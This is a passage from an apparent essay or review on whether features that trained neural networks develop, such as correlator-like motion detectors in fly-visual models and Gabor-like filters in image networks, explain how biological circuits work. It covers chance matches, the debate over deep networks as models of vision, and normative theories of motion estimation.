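The theorems show only that alternative networks exist, not that training will find them, and the contravariance argument is about the networks that training finds. Tschopp, Reiser and Turaga (2018), in *A Connectome Based Hexagonal Lattice Convolutional Network Model*, reported a case in which training found alternative networks. They modelled 43 cell types from the fly's visual system and trained the model to report the position and velocity of an object in natural videos. Some networks started with weights proportional to the fly's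 synapse counts. Others had the same connections, excitatory or inhibitory as in the fly, but random starting weights.

Every version of the network estimated velocity about equally well, with errors between 0.28 and 0.33 of a facet's width per time step. In the networks that started from the synapse counts, all four subtypes of T4 became direction-selective. In those that started from random weights, they did not, and direction selectivity appeared in other cells, including T3 and L4. When Tschopp and colleagues perturbed the random starting weights by 40%, it appeared in different cells again, such as L2 and Tm6.

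This task was arguably too easy to test contravariance, since the videos came from only eight sequences. But the later fly model had to estimate motion across whole scenes, and its 50 networks still ended up with a variety of parameter values. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* reports that networks with the fly's wiring but random parameters predicted direction selectivity poorly, and that trained networks given only the list of which cell types connect to which predicted neural activity poorly. The paper concludes that neither a circuit's wiring nor its task is enough to determine its mechanism.

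### With enough units, something will match

Researchers usually know which features they hope to find, and they have many units in a network to search, so a match could turn up by accident.

Take a unit that adds up four numbers: the brightness at a left point now and one frame ago, with weights a and b, and at a right point now and one frame ago, with weights c and d. Show it a drifting grating that shifts by a quarter of a cycle from one frame to the next and also differs by a quarter of a cycle between the two points. For a grating of contrast 1, the square of the unit's peak response is

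(a − d)² + (b + c)² for rightward motion, and

(a + d)² + (b − c)² for leftward motion.

If the weights are drawn independently from one normal distribution centred on zero, these two quantities are also independent and follow the same exponential distribution. The chance that either is at least k times the other is 2/(1 + k). For a peak response at least twice as high in one direction as in the other, k = 4 and the chance is 40%.

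An untrained layer of 100 such units would therefore contain about 40 with a clear preference for one direction. Even a tenfold preference (k = 100) occurs in 2% of random units, so the layer has an 86% chance of containing at least one. A researcher who finds and reports that unit after training the network may be reporting a preference that existed before training.

The problem grows when several kinds of match would count as a success. If each of 100 units has a 1% chance of accidentally resembling one particular cell type, the chance of at least one match is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. With five cell types on the list, it is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, which is over 99%. (Real units are not independent of one another, so these figures are only a guide.)

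Suppose a network has a 50% chance of sharing the fly's mechanism, and every network that shares it contains a unit with a tenfold preference. Finding such a unit should raise our confidence that the network shares the mechanism only to 54%, because 86% of random layers also contain one. A result that appeared in only 5% of networks with other mechanisms would raise it to 95%.

Researchers can guard against chance resemblances by counting all the units instead of showing the best ones, by running the same search on untrained networks, or by naming the unit before training. The connectome-constrained model does the last of these, since its wiring determines in advance which unit represents which cell. Its median prediction across the networks was correct for all 32 cell types whose preference for light or dark was known from experiments. Random guessing would get all 32 right about once in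 four billion attempts. But the networks with random parameters also predicted these preferences accurately, so the accuracy comes mostly from the wiring and the signs of the synapses, which the modellers had supplied. There is a similar dispute about networks that develop units resembling grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves.

### Prediction without a shared cause

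Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) argue in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* that even an accurate prediction that nobody has selected may be weak evidence about mechanism. A digital clock can predict the reading of a mechanical clock perfectly, although the two work in entirely different ways. They criticise the use of deep neural networks (DNNs), networks with many hidden layers, as models of how people and monkeys recognise objects. Researchers often score these models on how well they predict responses to a large, mixed set of images. The score averages over everything that varies between the images, so it doesn't show which properties of the images produced the match.

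Bowers and colleagues describe an experiment in which Dujmović and others trained a network on photographs containing small patches of pixels whose position gave away the category. The network learned to classify by the patches. The experimenters then compared it with recordings from a high-level visual area in monkeys by measuring how differently each system responded to every pair of images and correlating the two sets of differences. When they placed the patches so that their spacing followed the differences between categories in the monkey's brain, the correlation was as high as for networks trained on natural photographs. The placement was contrived, so the experiment shows that a shortcut can produce a high correlation, but not that high correlations usually come from shortcuts.

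Bowers and colleagues also cite evidence from V1. Brain-Score, a public benchmark that ranks models by how well they predict brain and behavioural data, had two V1 datasets at the time. One network scored 0.783 on the first, placing it in the top ten, but 0.245 on the second, placing it outside the top 110. They note that some classical models of V1 did substantially better than deep networks on Brain-Score's V1 data. This is hard to reconcile with Cao and Yamins's report that networks trained on recognition predict V1 better than simpler accounts do, though the disagreement may be due to the choice of dataset.

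They propose controlled experiments, in which the researcher changes one property of the stimulus to test a hypothesis. In their view, the best evidence for a model is that it passes "severe" tests, which it would probably fail if it were wrong in some relevant way. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) describes an object whose parts stay the same but are rearranged, so that a part once above another is now below it. People then classify the object differently, but the network does not. The same post quotes a complaint that peer review encourages researchers to design experiments that highlight similarities, which would make the selection problem worse.

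The 2022 paper drew many published replies. Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023), in *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, accept that some claims for the networks were exaggerated and that many of the failures are real, but regard them as failures of current networks that later ones may overcome. Networks used to classify by texture, for example, and some now rely on shape much as people do. They also argue that nobody should trust an explanation that makes no predictions. DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues (2023), in *Let's move forward*, complain that the critics dispute the leading models without offering alternatives and avoid public benchmarks. Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis*, describe deep networks as a language for expressing hypotheses, which suggests that one network's failure need not count against the rest. Op de Beeck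 and Bracci (2023) similarly see deep networks as a step towards a generic modelling framework for psychology.

In *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues replied that they had never proposed abandoning the networks. They call the ability to process photographs "a perk, not a barrier to entry" for a model of vision. They also point out that networks with different architectures and training objectives predict brain data about equally well. This seems to me the most damaging point for explanation transfer, because if a network trained to classify images and one trained to reconstruct them get similar scores, we can't tell from the scores which one works like the brain. Their critics were mostly defending deep networks as research tools, which can be useful without sharing the brain's mechanism.

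The argument is weaker for motion detection, where controlled experiments are routine. The tests of T4 and T5 units in the fly model used light and dark edges moving in twelve directions, so the experimenters knew which stimulus property the units responded to. They could still have missed a difference like the one between the enhancing and suppressing units.

### What a mechanistic explanation requires

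Some philosophers of science think a model needs more than good predictions, even under controlled conditions, to explain a phenomenon. Kaplan and Craver argue in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* (2011) that a model explains a phenomenon, rather than redescribing it, only if it plausibly maps onto the mechanism. Its variables should correspond to the mechanism's parts and what they do, and the mathematical dependencies between variables to causal relations between the parts.

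In explanation transfer, the correlator is the model and the trained network contains the mechanism. To meet the requirement, we would have to find separate parts of the network that carry out the correlator's delay, multiplication (at least roughly) and subtraction. Lengthening the delay should also lower the network's preferred temporal frequency. The suppressing unit fails this test even though it contains a delayed signal, because that signal lowers the output where the correlator's delayed signal would raise it.

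The requirement is just as demanding for receptive fields. One of Kaplan and Craver's cases is the difference of Gaussians, a formula for receptive fields in early vision that subtracts a broad bell curve from a narrow one. In *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues point out that even if a model detects edges by computing this difference, saying that brain cells compute it too is a further claim. A Gabor fit similarly describes the shape of a unit's field, but not how the wiring produces that shape or what later layers use it for. In 1988, for example, Lehky and Sejnowski found familiar-looking fields in a network they had trained to judge the curvature of shaded surfaces.

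Colaço, Craver and colleagues don't expect a complete mapping. Every model leaves things out, and it only has to be accurate about the features that someone attributes to the system. A researcher who compares a network's layer with a brain area, for example, doesn't mean that the two have the same number of units. A claim of transfer can be limited in the same way. A researcher might claim that a network's direction selectivity depends on delayed excitation without claiming anything about the exact shape of the delay filter.

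*Beyond Componential Constitution in the Brain* uses starburst amacrine cells, a type of motion-sensitive neuron, to argue that some good mechanistic explanations in neuroscience do not work by decomposing a system into organised parts. On that account, a mismatch between the parts of a network and those of a brain circuit would not always rule out a shared explanation.

### Predictions for motion, sound and early vision

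If resemblance is weak evidence, retraining a motion network from new random weights should often move direction selectivity to different units and change how it arises. Some networks would enhance the preferred direction, some would suppress the opposite one, and others would do both. Networks that match the fly on drifting gratings should often differ from it on flashes, on the three-point patterns or after damage. The 2018 fly networks fit the first prediction, but only on an easy task.

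If this view is right, some networks that localize sound accurately should have nothing like Jeffress's delay lines. Units tuned to interaural time difference (ITD) would be weak evidence of delay lines, because any unit that adds the same pure tone from the two ears will respond most at some ITD, whatever its weights, as long as both ears contribute.

If this view is right, Gabor-like filters should appear in networks trained on very different tasks, and networks whose first layers look alike should diverge in later ones. Researchers can look for that divergence using model metamers, which are artificial stimuli that a network treats as equivalent to a natural image or sound but that people often can't recognise.

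Only risky predictions that succeed would count as evidence against the view. Suppose someone uses the correlator to pick out the units that carry the delay, then correctly predicts how deleting them will change the response in each direction, in nearly every network, across many starting weights and several architectures. It would then be hard to call the resemblance superficial. A higher prediction score or a longer list of familiar-looking units would not be as convincing. But a sceptic can always think of another stimulus or deletion to try, so defenders of the view also need to say beforehand how many such tests an explanation must pass.

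## The view that convergence explains why a circuit exists, not how a network works

Ten networks could learn to estimate velocity and all respond like a correlator, even if some did so by enhancing responses to motion in one direction and others by suppressing responses to motion in the opposite direction. An explanation of the fly's circuit couldn't transfer to all of them, because they wouldn't share a mechanism. They would probably still agree because responding like a correlator is a good way to estimate velocity, rather than by chance.

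An intermediate view of convergence holds that if training for a task under stated constraints produces a feature, this is evidence that the feature helps with the task under those constraints. Convergence may therefore explain why a circuit with the feature exists, but it does not show that any particular network uses the feature as the brain does.

Clark and Fitzgerald provide much of the support for this view. Most models of motion detection describe how a circuit works. A normative model instead predicts what the circuit should look like if it were optimised for some task, which bears on why one solution evolved rather than another. When a biological feature appears in an optimised model, they regard this as a compelling argument that the feature contributes to performance. Such arguments are useful because recordings produce far more detail than anyone can interpret. For example, photoreceptors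 inhibit their neighbours, but measuring the inhibition more precisely won't show whether it matters for estimating velocity.

### What optimisation can establish

Clark and Fitzgerald also point out that optimisation shows only that a given task and set of constraints are sufficient to produce a feature. Other tasks and constraints might produce it too, and it is hard to know how many. If a network trained to estimate velocity develops a unit that responds like a cell in the fly, the cell may have evolved for estimating velocity, or for something else that favours the same response.

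The choice of objective can change which features are useful. If an object moves at 10° per second, to the left or right with equal probability, an observer who always answers "zero" is wrong by 10° per second. An observer who knows the exact speed but not the direction, and always answers "10° per second to the right", is correct half the time and wrong by 20° per second otherwise, which is a root-mean-square error of about 14° per second. Direction therefore matters more than speed for accuracy. But direction is one bit of information and an exact speed is many bits, so a system optimised to preserve information would prioritise speed. Nobody knows which of these objectives, if either, natural selection favoured in the fly.

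A feature can also help with a task without the animal using it. Fitzgerald and Clark optimised five extensions of the correlator for accuracy on moving natural scenes. One extension passed the contrast signals through a fixed curve before correlating them. All three curves they tried improved accuracy, but the resulting models poorly predicted how flies turn in response to artificial patterns of correlation. The other four extensions predicted the direction and approximate size of those turns.

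Not every feature of a trained network helps it, since training may leave alone some preferences that arose by chance. To show that direction selectivity helps, an experimenter could train a second network that can't develop it and see whether that network performs worse. Deleting the feature from the finished network instead tests whether that network has come to depend on it.

### Why a noisy eye should use a correlator

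The correlator has an unusually well-developed normative explanation. In *Statistical Mechanics and Visual Signal Processing*, Potters and Bialek (1994) asked which computation would give a fly the most accurate estimate of its own rotation from a row of noisy photoreceptors. They say they are modeling the problem the fly solves, not the neural circuitry that solves it.

The obvious way to measure velocity is with a gradient rule. Suppose brightness falls by 2 units per degree towards the right, and the pattern moves rightward at 50° per second. Brighter parts of the pattern keep arriving at each receptor, so its signal rises by 100 units per second. Dividing the rise per second by the fall per degree gives 100/2 = 50° per second. If the contrast doubles, the two numbers become 200 and 4, and the answer is still 50. In symbols, with brightness I,

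v = −(∂I/∂t)/(∂I/∂x).

Some papers leave out the minus sign, which only changes the direction that counts as positive.

The trouble comes from the division. Suppose the receptors measure the spatial slope with an error of 0.1 units per degree. Where the true slope is 2, the measured slope lies between 1.9 and 2.1, and the estimate lies between 53 and 48° per second. Where the true slope is only 0.12, the signal rises by 6 units per second and the same error gives:

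| Measured slope | Estimated velocity (true value 50° per second) |
|---|---|
| 0.22 | 27° per second |
| 0.12 | 50° per second |
| 0.02 | 300° per second |

A slightly larger error, of 0.14, could turn the slope into −0.02 and the estimate into −300° per second, which is very fast motion in the wrong direction. Errors in the temporal measurement also do more harm where the slope is small. An error of 10 units per second changes the estimate by 5° per second where the slope is 2, but by 100° per second where the slope is 0.1.

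A version of the problem with a single receptor location shows what to do instead. Write g for the fall in brightness per degree and h for the rise per second, and assume that g is exact while h contains noise:

1. Before looking, the observer expects velocities to follow a bell curve centred on zero, with variance V.
2. The measurement is h = gv + noise, and the noise has variance N.
3. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a velocity v given the measurement is proportional to exp[−v²/2V − (h − gv)²/2N]. The first term penalises velocities that are rare, and the second penalises velocities that fit the measurement badly.
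4. This is another bell curve. Its peak, which is also its average and so the estimate with the smallest mean squared error, is where v/V = g(h − gv)/N.
5. Solving for v gives

**v̂ = gh/(g² + N/V).**

When the slope is steep compared with the noise, N/V hardly matters and the best estimate is h/g, the gradient rule. When the slope is shallow, g² hardly matters and the best estimate is proportional to gh, the product of the two derivatives.

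A correlator computes that product. For a short delay τ, the delayed signal L′ is roughly L − τ ∂L/∂t, so L′R − LR′ becomes τ(L ∂R/∂t − R ∂L/∂t). If the receptors are a small angle Δ apart, averaging this over the whole eye gives 2τΔ times the average of gh.

With noise of 10 units per second and typical velocities of 100° per second, N/V = 0.01. At a slope of 2, the estimate is 99.8% of what the gradient rule gives, and at a slope of 0.1 it is half. At a slope of 0.02, noise of 10 units per second would shift the gradient rule's answer by 500° per second but shifts this estimate by only 19° per second. But the estimate is strongly biased at that slope, averaging about 2° per second for a true velocity of 50° per second. When the evidence is poor, the best guess is close to zero because small velocities are the most common.

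Potters and Bialek solved a harder version, with many receptors and a scene that the fly doesn't know in advance. For signals that are weak compared with the noise, they expanded the best estimate as a series in powers of the signals. The constant term vanishes by symmetry, and the terms containing only one receptor's signal vanish because contrast averages to zero. The first nonzero terms multiply signals from pairs of receptors and change sign when the motion reverses. These terms form a correlator whose filters depend on the noise, the typical motion and how brightness varies across natural scenes.

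When receptor noise is negligible, the estimate becomes a sum of gh over the eye, divided by a constant plus a sum of g². The constant remains because scenes can change without any rotation, as when leaves flutter. Potters and Bialek found no simple formula for the cases in between, but their series suggests a smooth change from one rule to the other. The best averaging time also shrinks as signals improve, from the time over which the image stays correlated with itself in a noisy eye to zero in a perfect one.

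Unlike the ten-weight detector, this estimator could use any operation. It becomes a correlator because noise makes the more complicated products negligible. Theorists already knew that the correlator is the simplest computation that can detect direction, but not why a brain should use nothing more complex. According to Potters and Bialek's theory, it should do so when its signals are noisy. The correlator's confusion of speed with contrast and stripe width may therefore be a reasonable tradeoff for resistance to noise, rather than a defect of insect brains.

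This explanation applies equally well to the motion energy model, so we can't use it to predict the effect of deleting half of the circuit. A trained network might behave like a correlator for the reason Potters and Bialek give and still compute its answer by another method.

### The test in the fly

Correlator-like behaviour in flies was well known before 1994, so it hardly counts as a success for the theory. Bialek and de Ruyter van Steveninck acknowledge this in *Features and dimensions* (2005) and say the real test is whether the fly switches to the gradient rule when its signals are good.

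Haag, Denk and Borst (2004), in *Fly motion vision is based on Reichardt detectors*, tested whether flies switch between a correlator and a gradient detector. They showed flies moving striped patterns over a wide range of brightness and contrast, and measured the responses of neurons that collect local motion signals from across the eye. At every brightness and contrast they tested, the speed that produced the strongest response varied with stripe width, as it does for a correlator. A gradient detector's response should depend on speed alone.

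They also measured calcium in small parts of the neurons' dendrites, the branches that receive input. The products inside a correlator ripple as each stripe passes, and some of the ripple remains if the two halves don't cancel perfectly. A gradient detector viewing steady motion should give a steady output. The calcium signal rippled throughout, and according to AcaWiki's summary of the experiment, the variation grew with contrast, the opposite of what is expected from a gradient detector. The contrasts went up to about 90%.

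Clark and Fitzgerald offer two possible explanations for why the fly did not switch to a gradient rule. A circuit that changes form with the noise level may be difficult to evolve. Or the experiment may have reduced the wrong noise. More light and contrast make the photoreceptor signals more reliable, but natural scenes also vary in contrast and structure, and this variation may limit the estimate even in perfect light. If so, flies would never meet the conditions that favour a gradient rule.

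*Ambitions for theory in the physics of life* (2024) later noted that the theory alone could not show whether the changeover happens under conditions that real brains encounter. Sinha, Bialek and de Ruyter van Steveninck (2021) measured those conditions in *Optimal Local Estimates of Visual Motion in a Natural Environment*. They built a camera whose 61 light detectors matched the spacing and blur of a blowfly's eye, attached gyroscopes to record its rotation, and waved it about during a half-hour walk in the woods at noon on a sunny day. For each combination of spatial and temporal derivative, they averaged the velocities that the gyroscopes recorded when that combination occurred. This average is the best estimate of velocity from those two derivatives, whatever formula it follows.

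If the gradient rule were best, the estimate should shrink as the spatial slope gets steeper and the temporal change stays fixed. For most of the data, the estimate instead grew in proportion to the slope, as the product of the two would, and it showed signs of shrinking only at rare, very steep slopes. Photon noise can't have been the main reason for this pattern, because the camera gathered more light than a fly's eye and had much less noise. Sinha and colleagues suggest that rotation in other directions, such as pitch, is one source of the remaining uncertainty.

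This makes the second explanation more convincing than the first. The evidence still comes from a single walk in one wood, with the movement of a person's arm substituting for a fly's flight. It also concerns estimates from neighbouring receptors rather than from the whole eye. That difference matters because Potters and Bialek showed that any correlator that averages over time makes some errors that extra receptors can't remove.

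Bialek and de Ruyter van Steveninck had also found signs of division in the fly. They recorded from H1, a neuron that responds to horizontal motion across a wide field, while a striped pattern changed at random. They described each stretch of the stimulus with 200 numbers and asked which combinations of them affected the cell's firing. Only four did, built mostly from two filters in time, one approximately the derivative of the other. The firing rate varied about a hundredfold with a correlator-like combination of the four. For a given value of that combination, the cell fired less when the spatial slopes were steep. Dividing by a constant plus the squared slope, as required by the theory, brought the scattered data close to a single curve, along which firing varied almost a thousandfold.

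The two fly experiments may be compatible. Dividing by contrast would limit H1's response without changing the speed at which a given grating excites it most. H1 could then be a correlator with a gain control, or it could follow the optimal formula over a limited range. Bialek and de Ruyter van Steveninck chose the constant to give the tightest curve, so the fit alone doesn't show that the fly uses the best value. A plain correlator still doesn't easily explain some behaviour. For example, according to AcaWiki's summary, honeybees flying down a tunnel respond to the true speed of the image.

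A critic could object that the explanation was changed after its prediction failed, from photon noise to the noise in natural scenes. The camera measurements answer part of this objection because they don't use any data from flies. But other explanations based on optimality carry the same risk. Clark and Fitzgerald think a circuit is almost certainly not optimal by any measure anyone can currently write down, but almost certainly optimal if the definition includes every biological constraint. They prefer to ask how a circuit differs from an optimised one, which makes a failed prediction informative.

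Trained networks allow a more direct test than flies do, because an experimenter can change the noise and retrain them. If noise explains the correlator, networks trained on clean signals should move towards the gradient rule. Consistent with this, Clark and Fitzgerald report that one fly-like model matched the fly best after noisy training. Such an experiment can support an explanation of why the networks respond as they do, even if nobody knows how they produce the response.

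### Where the three views part

| | Hard tasks force the same solution | Resemblance is weak evidence | Convergence explains why, not how |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cause of the match** | The difficulty of the task | Often chance, selective searching or built-in structure | The task together with noise, natural statistics and other constraints |
| **Share supplied by the modeller** | Small, if the task is hard enough | Possibly most of it | Part of the explanation |
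| **From receptive field to function** | A close match suggests the same role | A match is poor evidence of the role | A match suggests usefulness, but the role needs its own test |
| **Beyond the early stages** | Agreement should continue | Agreement should often break down | The explanation reaches as far as someone can specify the task and constraints |

Changing one ingredient of training at a time can separate the possible causes of a match. If a filter appears whatever the task, as long as the images are natural, then the difficulty of the task did not force it. Someone who holds the intermediate view can still attribute the filter to the images, but must drop the claim that it exists to serve the task. If the filter also appears without training, neither the images nor the task explains it.

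The modeller's contribution to the result is harder to judge because every network has some architecture. On the intermediate view, modellers may copy wiring from a fly if they include it in their conclusion, by saying that a network with this wiring develops these responses when trained on a motion task. They would then remove the copied details one by one to find out which ones the result depends on.

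For receptive fields, deleting units can help distinguish between the views. If deleting a unit with a familiar field does not have the effect that the biological account predicts, that result would rule out the claim that the network works like the brain. The field may still be useful for the task in some other way, which could explain why it exists.

The other two views make opposite predictions about what happens deeper in a network. The intermediate view makes no general prediction there, because its explanations need a definite task and definite constraints. Potters and Bialek could write down what a fly must estimate, what it measures and where the noise enters. Doing the same for a neuron that responds to faces or melodies is much harder, and without such a specification, saying that the neuron "helps with the task" is little more than a guess.

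## Whether oriented filters come from the task or from the statistics of images

Gabor-like filters appear in so many image-processing networks that researchers could test the possible causes by varying the task, the images, the number of units and the use of convolution one at a time. The earliest of these models were trained only to represent photographs, so their filters can't have come from learning to recognise objects.

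### Sparse coding

Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, treated a small patch of a photograph as a weighted sum of patterns. The patterns φ<sub>i</sub> are the same for every patch, while the weights a<sub>i</sub> change from one patch to the next. Training looks for patterns that make this cost small:

**E = Σ (I − Σ a<sub>i</sub>φ<sub>i</sub>)² + λ Σ S(a<sub>i</sub>/σ)**

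In the first term, I is the patch, and the outer sum runs over its pixels. The term penalises lost information by measuring how badly the weighted patterns reproduce the patch. On its own, it can't determine which patterns are learned, because a 16 × 16 patch has 256 pixels and any 256 independent patterns can rebuild it perfectly, even if each pattern is just a single pixel.

The second term penalises descriptions that use many patterns at once. One choice for S is log(1 + x²). If there are two patterns and σ = 1, the penalty is log 26 ≈ 3.3 for the weights (5, 0) and log 10 + log 17 ≈ 5.1 for (3, 4), although both pairs have the same sum of squares. The constant λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity, and σ only sets the scale.

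For each patch, the weights first settle to their best values. A weight rises if its pattern matches the patch, falls if other active patterns already account for the same pixels, and drifts towards zero because of the penalty. Each pattern then changes slightly towards the part of the patch that the reconstruction missed, in proportion to its weight. Doubling every pattern and halving every weight would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, so Olshausen and Field adjusted the patterns' overall strength to keep all the weights at the same variance.

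Training started with 192 random patterns and used about 400,000 patches from ten photographs of natural scenes. The vast majority of the patterns became small oriented stripes at various positions and scales.

In control experiments, the same model learned single pixels from artificial images made of scattered pixels, gratings from images made of a few overlapping gratings, and Gabor functions from images made of Gabor functions. The stripes therefore came from the photographs, since the method has no built-in preference for them.

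Pairwise correlations between pixels are not enough to produce oriented filters. Principal component analysis, which uses only those correlations, gave patterns that spread across the whole image patch. Its results looked the same after Olshausen and Field scrambled the alignment of the spatial frequencies in the photographs, which destroys edges but preserves the correlations.

### Independent components

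Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, replaced the goal of sparseness with statistical independence. They looked for a set of filters in which knowing one filter's output gives no information about the others' outputs.

Independence is a stronger demand than removing pairwise correlations. If W is the matrix of filters and C is the covariance matrix of the pixels, any W for which WᵀW = C⁻¹ removes the correlations. But if W satisfies this condition, so does QW for any rotation Q, because (QW)ᵀ(QW) = WᵀW. The condition leaves infinitely many sets of filters to choose from. Bell and Sejnowski compared three of them, using 17,595 patches from four photographs:

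| Method | Resulting filters | Kurtosis of outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | Gratings across the whole patch | 3.7 |
| Symmetric whitening | Centre-surround spots | 4.5 |
| Independent component analysis (ICA) | Local and mostly oriented | 10.0 |

Kurtosis is zero for a bell curve and high when an output is usually near zero but occasionally very large. Independence therefore also led to sparse outputs, which helps explain why the two methods agree. In a photograph, pixels along an edge change together in a way that pairwise correlations don't capture, and an oriented filter can represent the whole pattern with one number.

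Sparse coding and ICA produce oriented filters without a recognition task, so the task isn't necessary. But both methods have an explicit goal that ordinary recognition networks lack, so those networks might learn similar filters for another reason.

### AlexNet's first layer

AlexNet, which Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton introduced in 2012, learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Its first layer has 96 filters of 11 × 11 pixels. Many are oriented stripes that resemble the receptive fields of neurons in V1. Others are blobs of colour or stripes of contrasting colours.

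The Gabor formula doesn't describe colour, and a blob has no orientation. Primate V1 does contain colour-selective cells, but the blobs resemble them much less closely than the striped filters resemble orientation-selective cells. The division of AlexNet's filters into coloured and colourless ones also depended partly on its hardware. Krizhevsky and colleagues split the network between two graphics processors with limited connections between them, and in every run one processor's filters were mostly colourless while the other's were mostly coloured.

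Other networks also learn this mixture. *Convergent Learning* (2015) describes Gabor-like filters and colour blobs as the usual result of training on natural images. Both kinds of filter recurred across its four networks, but the networks differed in which filters responded most strongly. Black and blue filters dominated in one network but not in the others.

One explanation for the blobs is that a single layer performs filtering that the brain divides between stages. *Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs* (2021) added a filtering stage before the usual first layer. After training, that layer contained only sharply oriented filters, whereas without the extra stage it contained round filters too. However, the paper's later analyses used only the 48 filters that correlated best with a Gabor function, so those analyses can't show how common good matches are.

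### Random labels and random filters

If the recognition task produces the first layer's filters, training on a meaningless task should produce different ones. Chowers and Weiss (2022) tested this in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?* by assigning random categories to images, so that a network could only memorise them.

First layers were compared by their "energy profile", which is roughly a layer's total sensitivity to coarse, medium and fine detail, with the levels of detail defined by the principal components of the training images. Profiles had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 between networks that started from different random weights, and 0.90 to 0.96 between networks trained on true and random labels. The profiles of untrained layers were unrelated.

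Chowers and Weiss explain this with a simplified linear network. If component i has strength s in the images, the network's sensitivity to it after t training steps of size η is proportional to

[1 − (1 − ηs²)<sup>t</sup>] / s.

The labels don't appear in the formula. With η = 0.005 and three illustrative strengths, it gives:

| Training steps | Coarse detail (s = 10) | Medium detail (s = 3) | Fine detail (s = 1) |
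|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.005 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.99 |

Gradient descent learns the strong, coarse components of images first. With endless training, the network's sensitivity to each component would become inversely proportional to the component's strength, which removes the correlations between pixels. Training that stops earlier leaves sensitivity highest at medium detail, as in real networks. The formula's predictions correlated at 0.9 or more with the sensitivities of networks trained on several datasets.

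The energy profile can't show that Gabor filters appear even with random labels. It depends on the filters only through WᵀW, which is the same for all three methods that Bell and Sejnowski compared, so gratings, spots and oriented edges can have the same profile. In a related result for 70 networks, *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that the filters' covariance had lined up with that of the image patches, although this was not obvious from individual filters. The random-label experiments explain why first layers favour medium detail, but they don't explain why so many of their filters are striped.

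Other results suggest that recognition doesn't require a particular kind of filter in the first layer. When Chowers and Weiss froze that layer at its random starting weights and trained only the later layers, deep networks performed about as well as fully trained ones. *Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness* (2019) instead forced early filters to be Gabor functions, also without losing accuracy.

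A supporter of the view that hard tasks force one solution could object that the frozen networks were tested under easy conditions. They sorted tiny images into only ten categories, and their first layers had 64 filters for patches of 27 numbers (3 × 3 pixels in three colours). Even random filters lose little information when they outnumber the inputs, and later layers can compensate.

Labels can also shape the first layer if they depend directly on local detail. When Chowers and Weiss labeled images by how much of one particular component they contained, the profiles for true and random labels no longer matched. Ordinary object categories have almost no correlation with single components, which is probably why learning to recognize objects has so little effect on the profile.

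### A narrow optic nerve

The first layer should matter more when it can't pass on all the information it receives. The optic nerve is such a bottleneck because it has far fewer fibres than the retina has photoreceptors or V1 has neurons. Cells at the retina's output have centre-surround receptive fields, in which light at the centre has the opposite effect to light in the surrounding ring. Oriented receptive fields become common only in V1.

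Lindsey, Ocko and colleagues (2019), in *A Unified Theory of Early Visual Representations from Retina to Cortex*, built a network with a two-layer "retina" followed by a "brain" and trained it to classify small greyscale photographs. Most layers had 32 channels, a channel being one filter applied at every position. They varied the number of channels at the retina's output:

| Channels at the retina's output | Filters at the retina's output | Filters in the next layer |
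|---|---|---|
| 32 | Mostly oriented | No centre-surround fields |
| 4, 2 or 1 | Centre-surround | Mostly oriented |

The task and the images were the same throughout, so the bottleneck alone moved the first oriented filters one layer deeper. This may be because a single channel with a vertically striped filter would barely respond to horizontal edges, whereas a round filter responds to edges of every orientation. With 32 channels, the network has room for separate filters for different orientations.

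Lindsey and colleagues then added a second narrow layer, corresponding to the relay in the thalamus between the retina and V1. Both narrow layers developed centre-surround filters, and oriented ones appeared where the network widened again. They also checked whether the limit on the number of filter types was responsible. When they let every position have its own filter, keeping the number of units small, centre-surround fields still emerged. (They had to start this version from a partly trained network, because it had too many weights to train from scratch.)

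The match extends to some of the wiring. The oriented units mostly received input from centre-surround units lined up along the preferred edge, as David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had proposed for V1. This is a stronger match than similar filters alone, although Lindsey and colleagues caution that nobody has shown that the brain is wired like their simulation. The first layer of their model retina had no clear structure, so the resemblance begins at the second layer.

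*Spatial and Colour Opponency in Anatomically Constrained Deep Networks* (2019) extended the experiment to colour and found that networks with a bottleneck also develop units that some colours excite and others inhibit, like cells in the primate visual system.

Recognition does influence the early filters when little processing follows them. In Lindsey and colleagues' networks, a retina followed by a shallow brain discarded more of the image but separated the categories better, whereas one followed by a deep brain passed on a more faithful, nearly linear version of the scene. Slapik (2025), in *Computational evidence for an inverse relationship between retinal and brain complexity*, found a similar trend in 40 networks with two to five layers. In the two-layer networks, first-layer units responded more selectively to particular images, and a linear classifier could identify the categories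 more accurately from their responses. Slapik compares this trend to the difference between frogs, whose retinas contain cells that respond to small, dark, jerkily moving objects, and primates, which do most such processing in the brain.

### Oriented filters at every layer?

*Why Convolutional Networks Learn Oriented Bandpass Filters* (Hadji and Wildes, 2020) attributes the filters to convolution rather than to images or tasks. When a sine wave enters a convolutional filter, the output is a sine wave of the same frequency, changed only in height and position. This makes sine waves the natural building blocks of convolution. Sine waves extend forever, but a network's filters are small. Multiplying a sine wave by a window that fades towards the edges makes it local, and if the window is a bell curve, the result is a Gabor-like filter.

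This argument applies to every convolutional layer, so Hadji and Wildes fitted such filters to all the layers of AlexNet and two later networks, ResNet50 and VGG16. In AlexNet the median error was below 0.04 in the first layer and below 0.02 in the others. For comparison, adding about 6% noise to a perfect filter gave an error of 0.04. They also cite Ralph Linsker's 1986 simulations, which produced oriented filters from pure noise, so natural images may not be necessary either.

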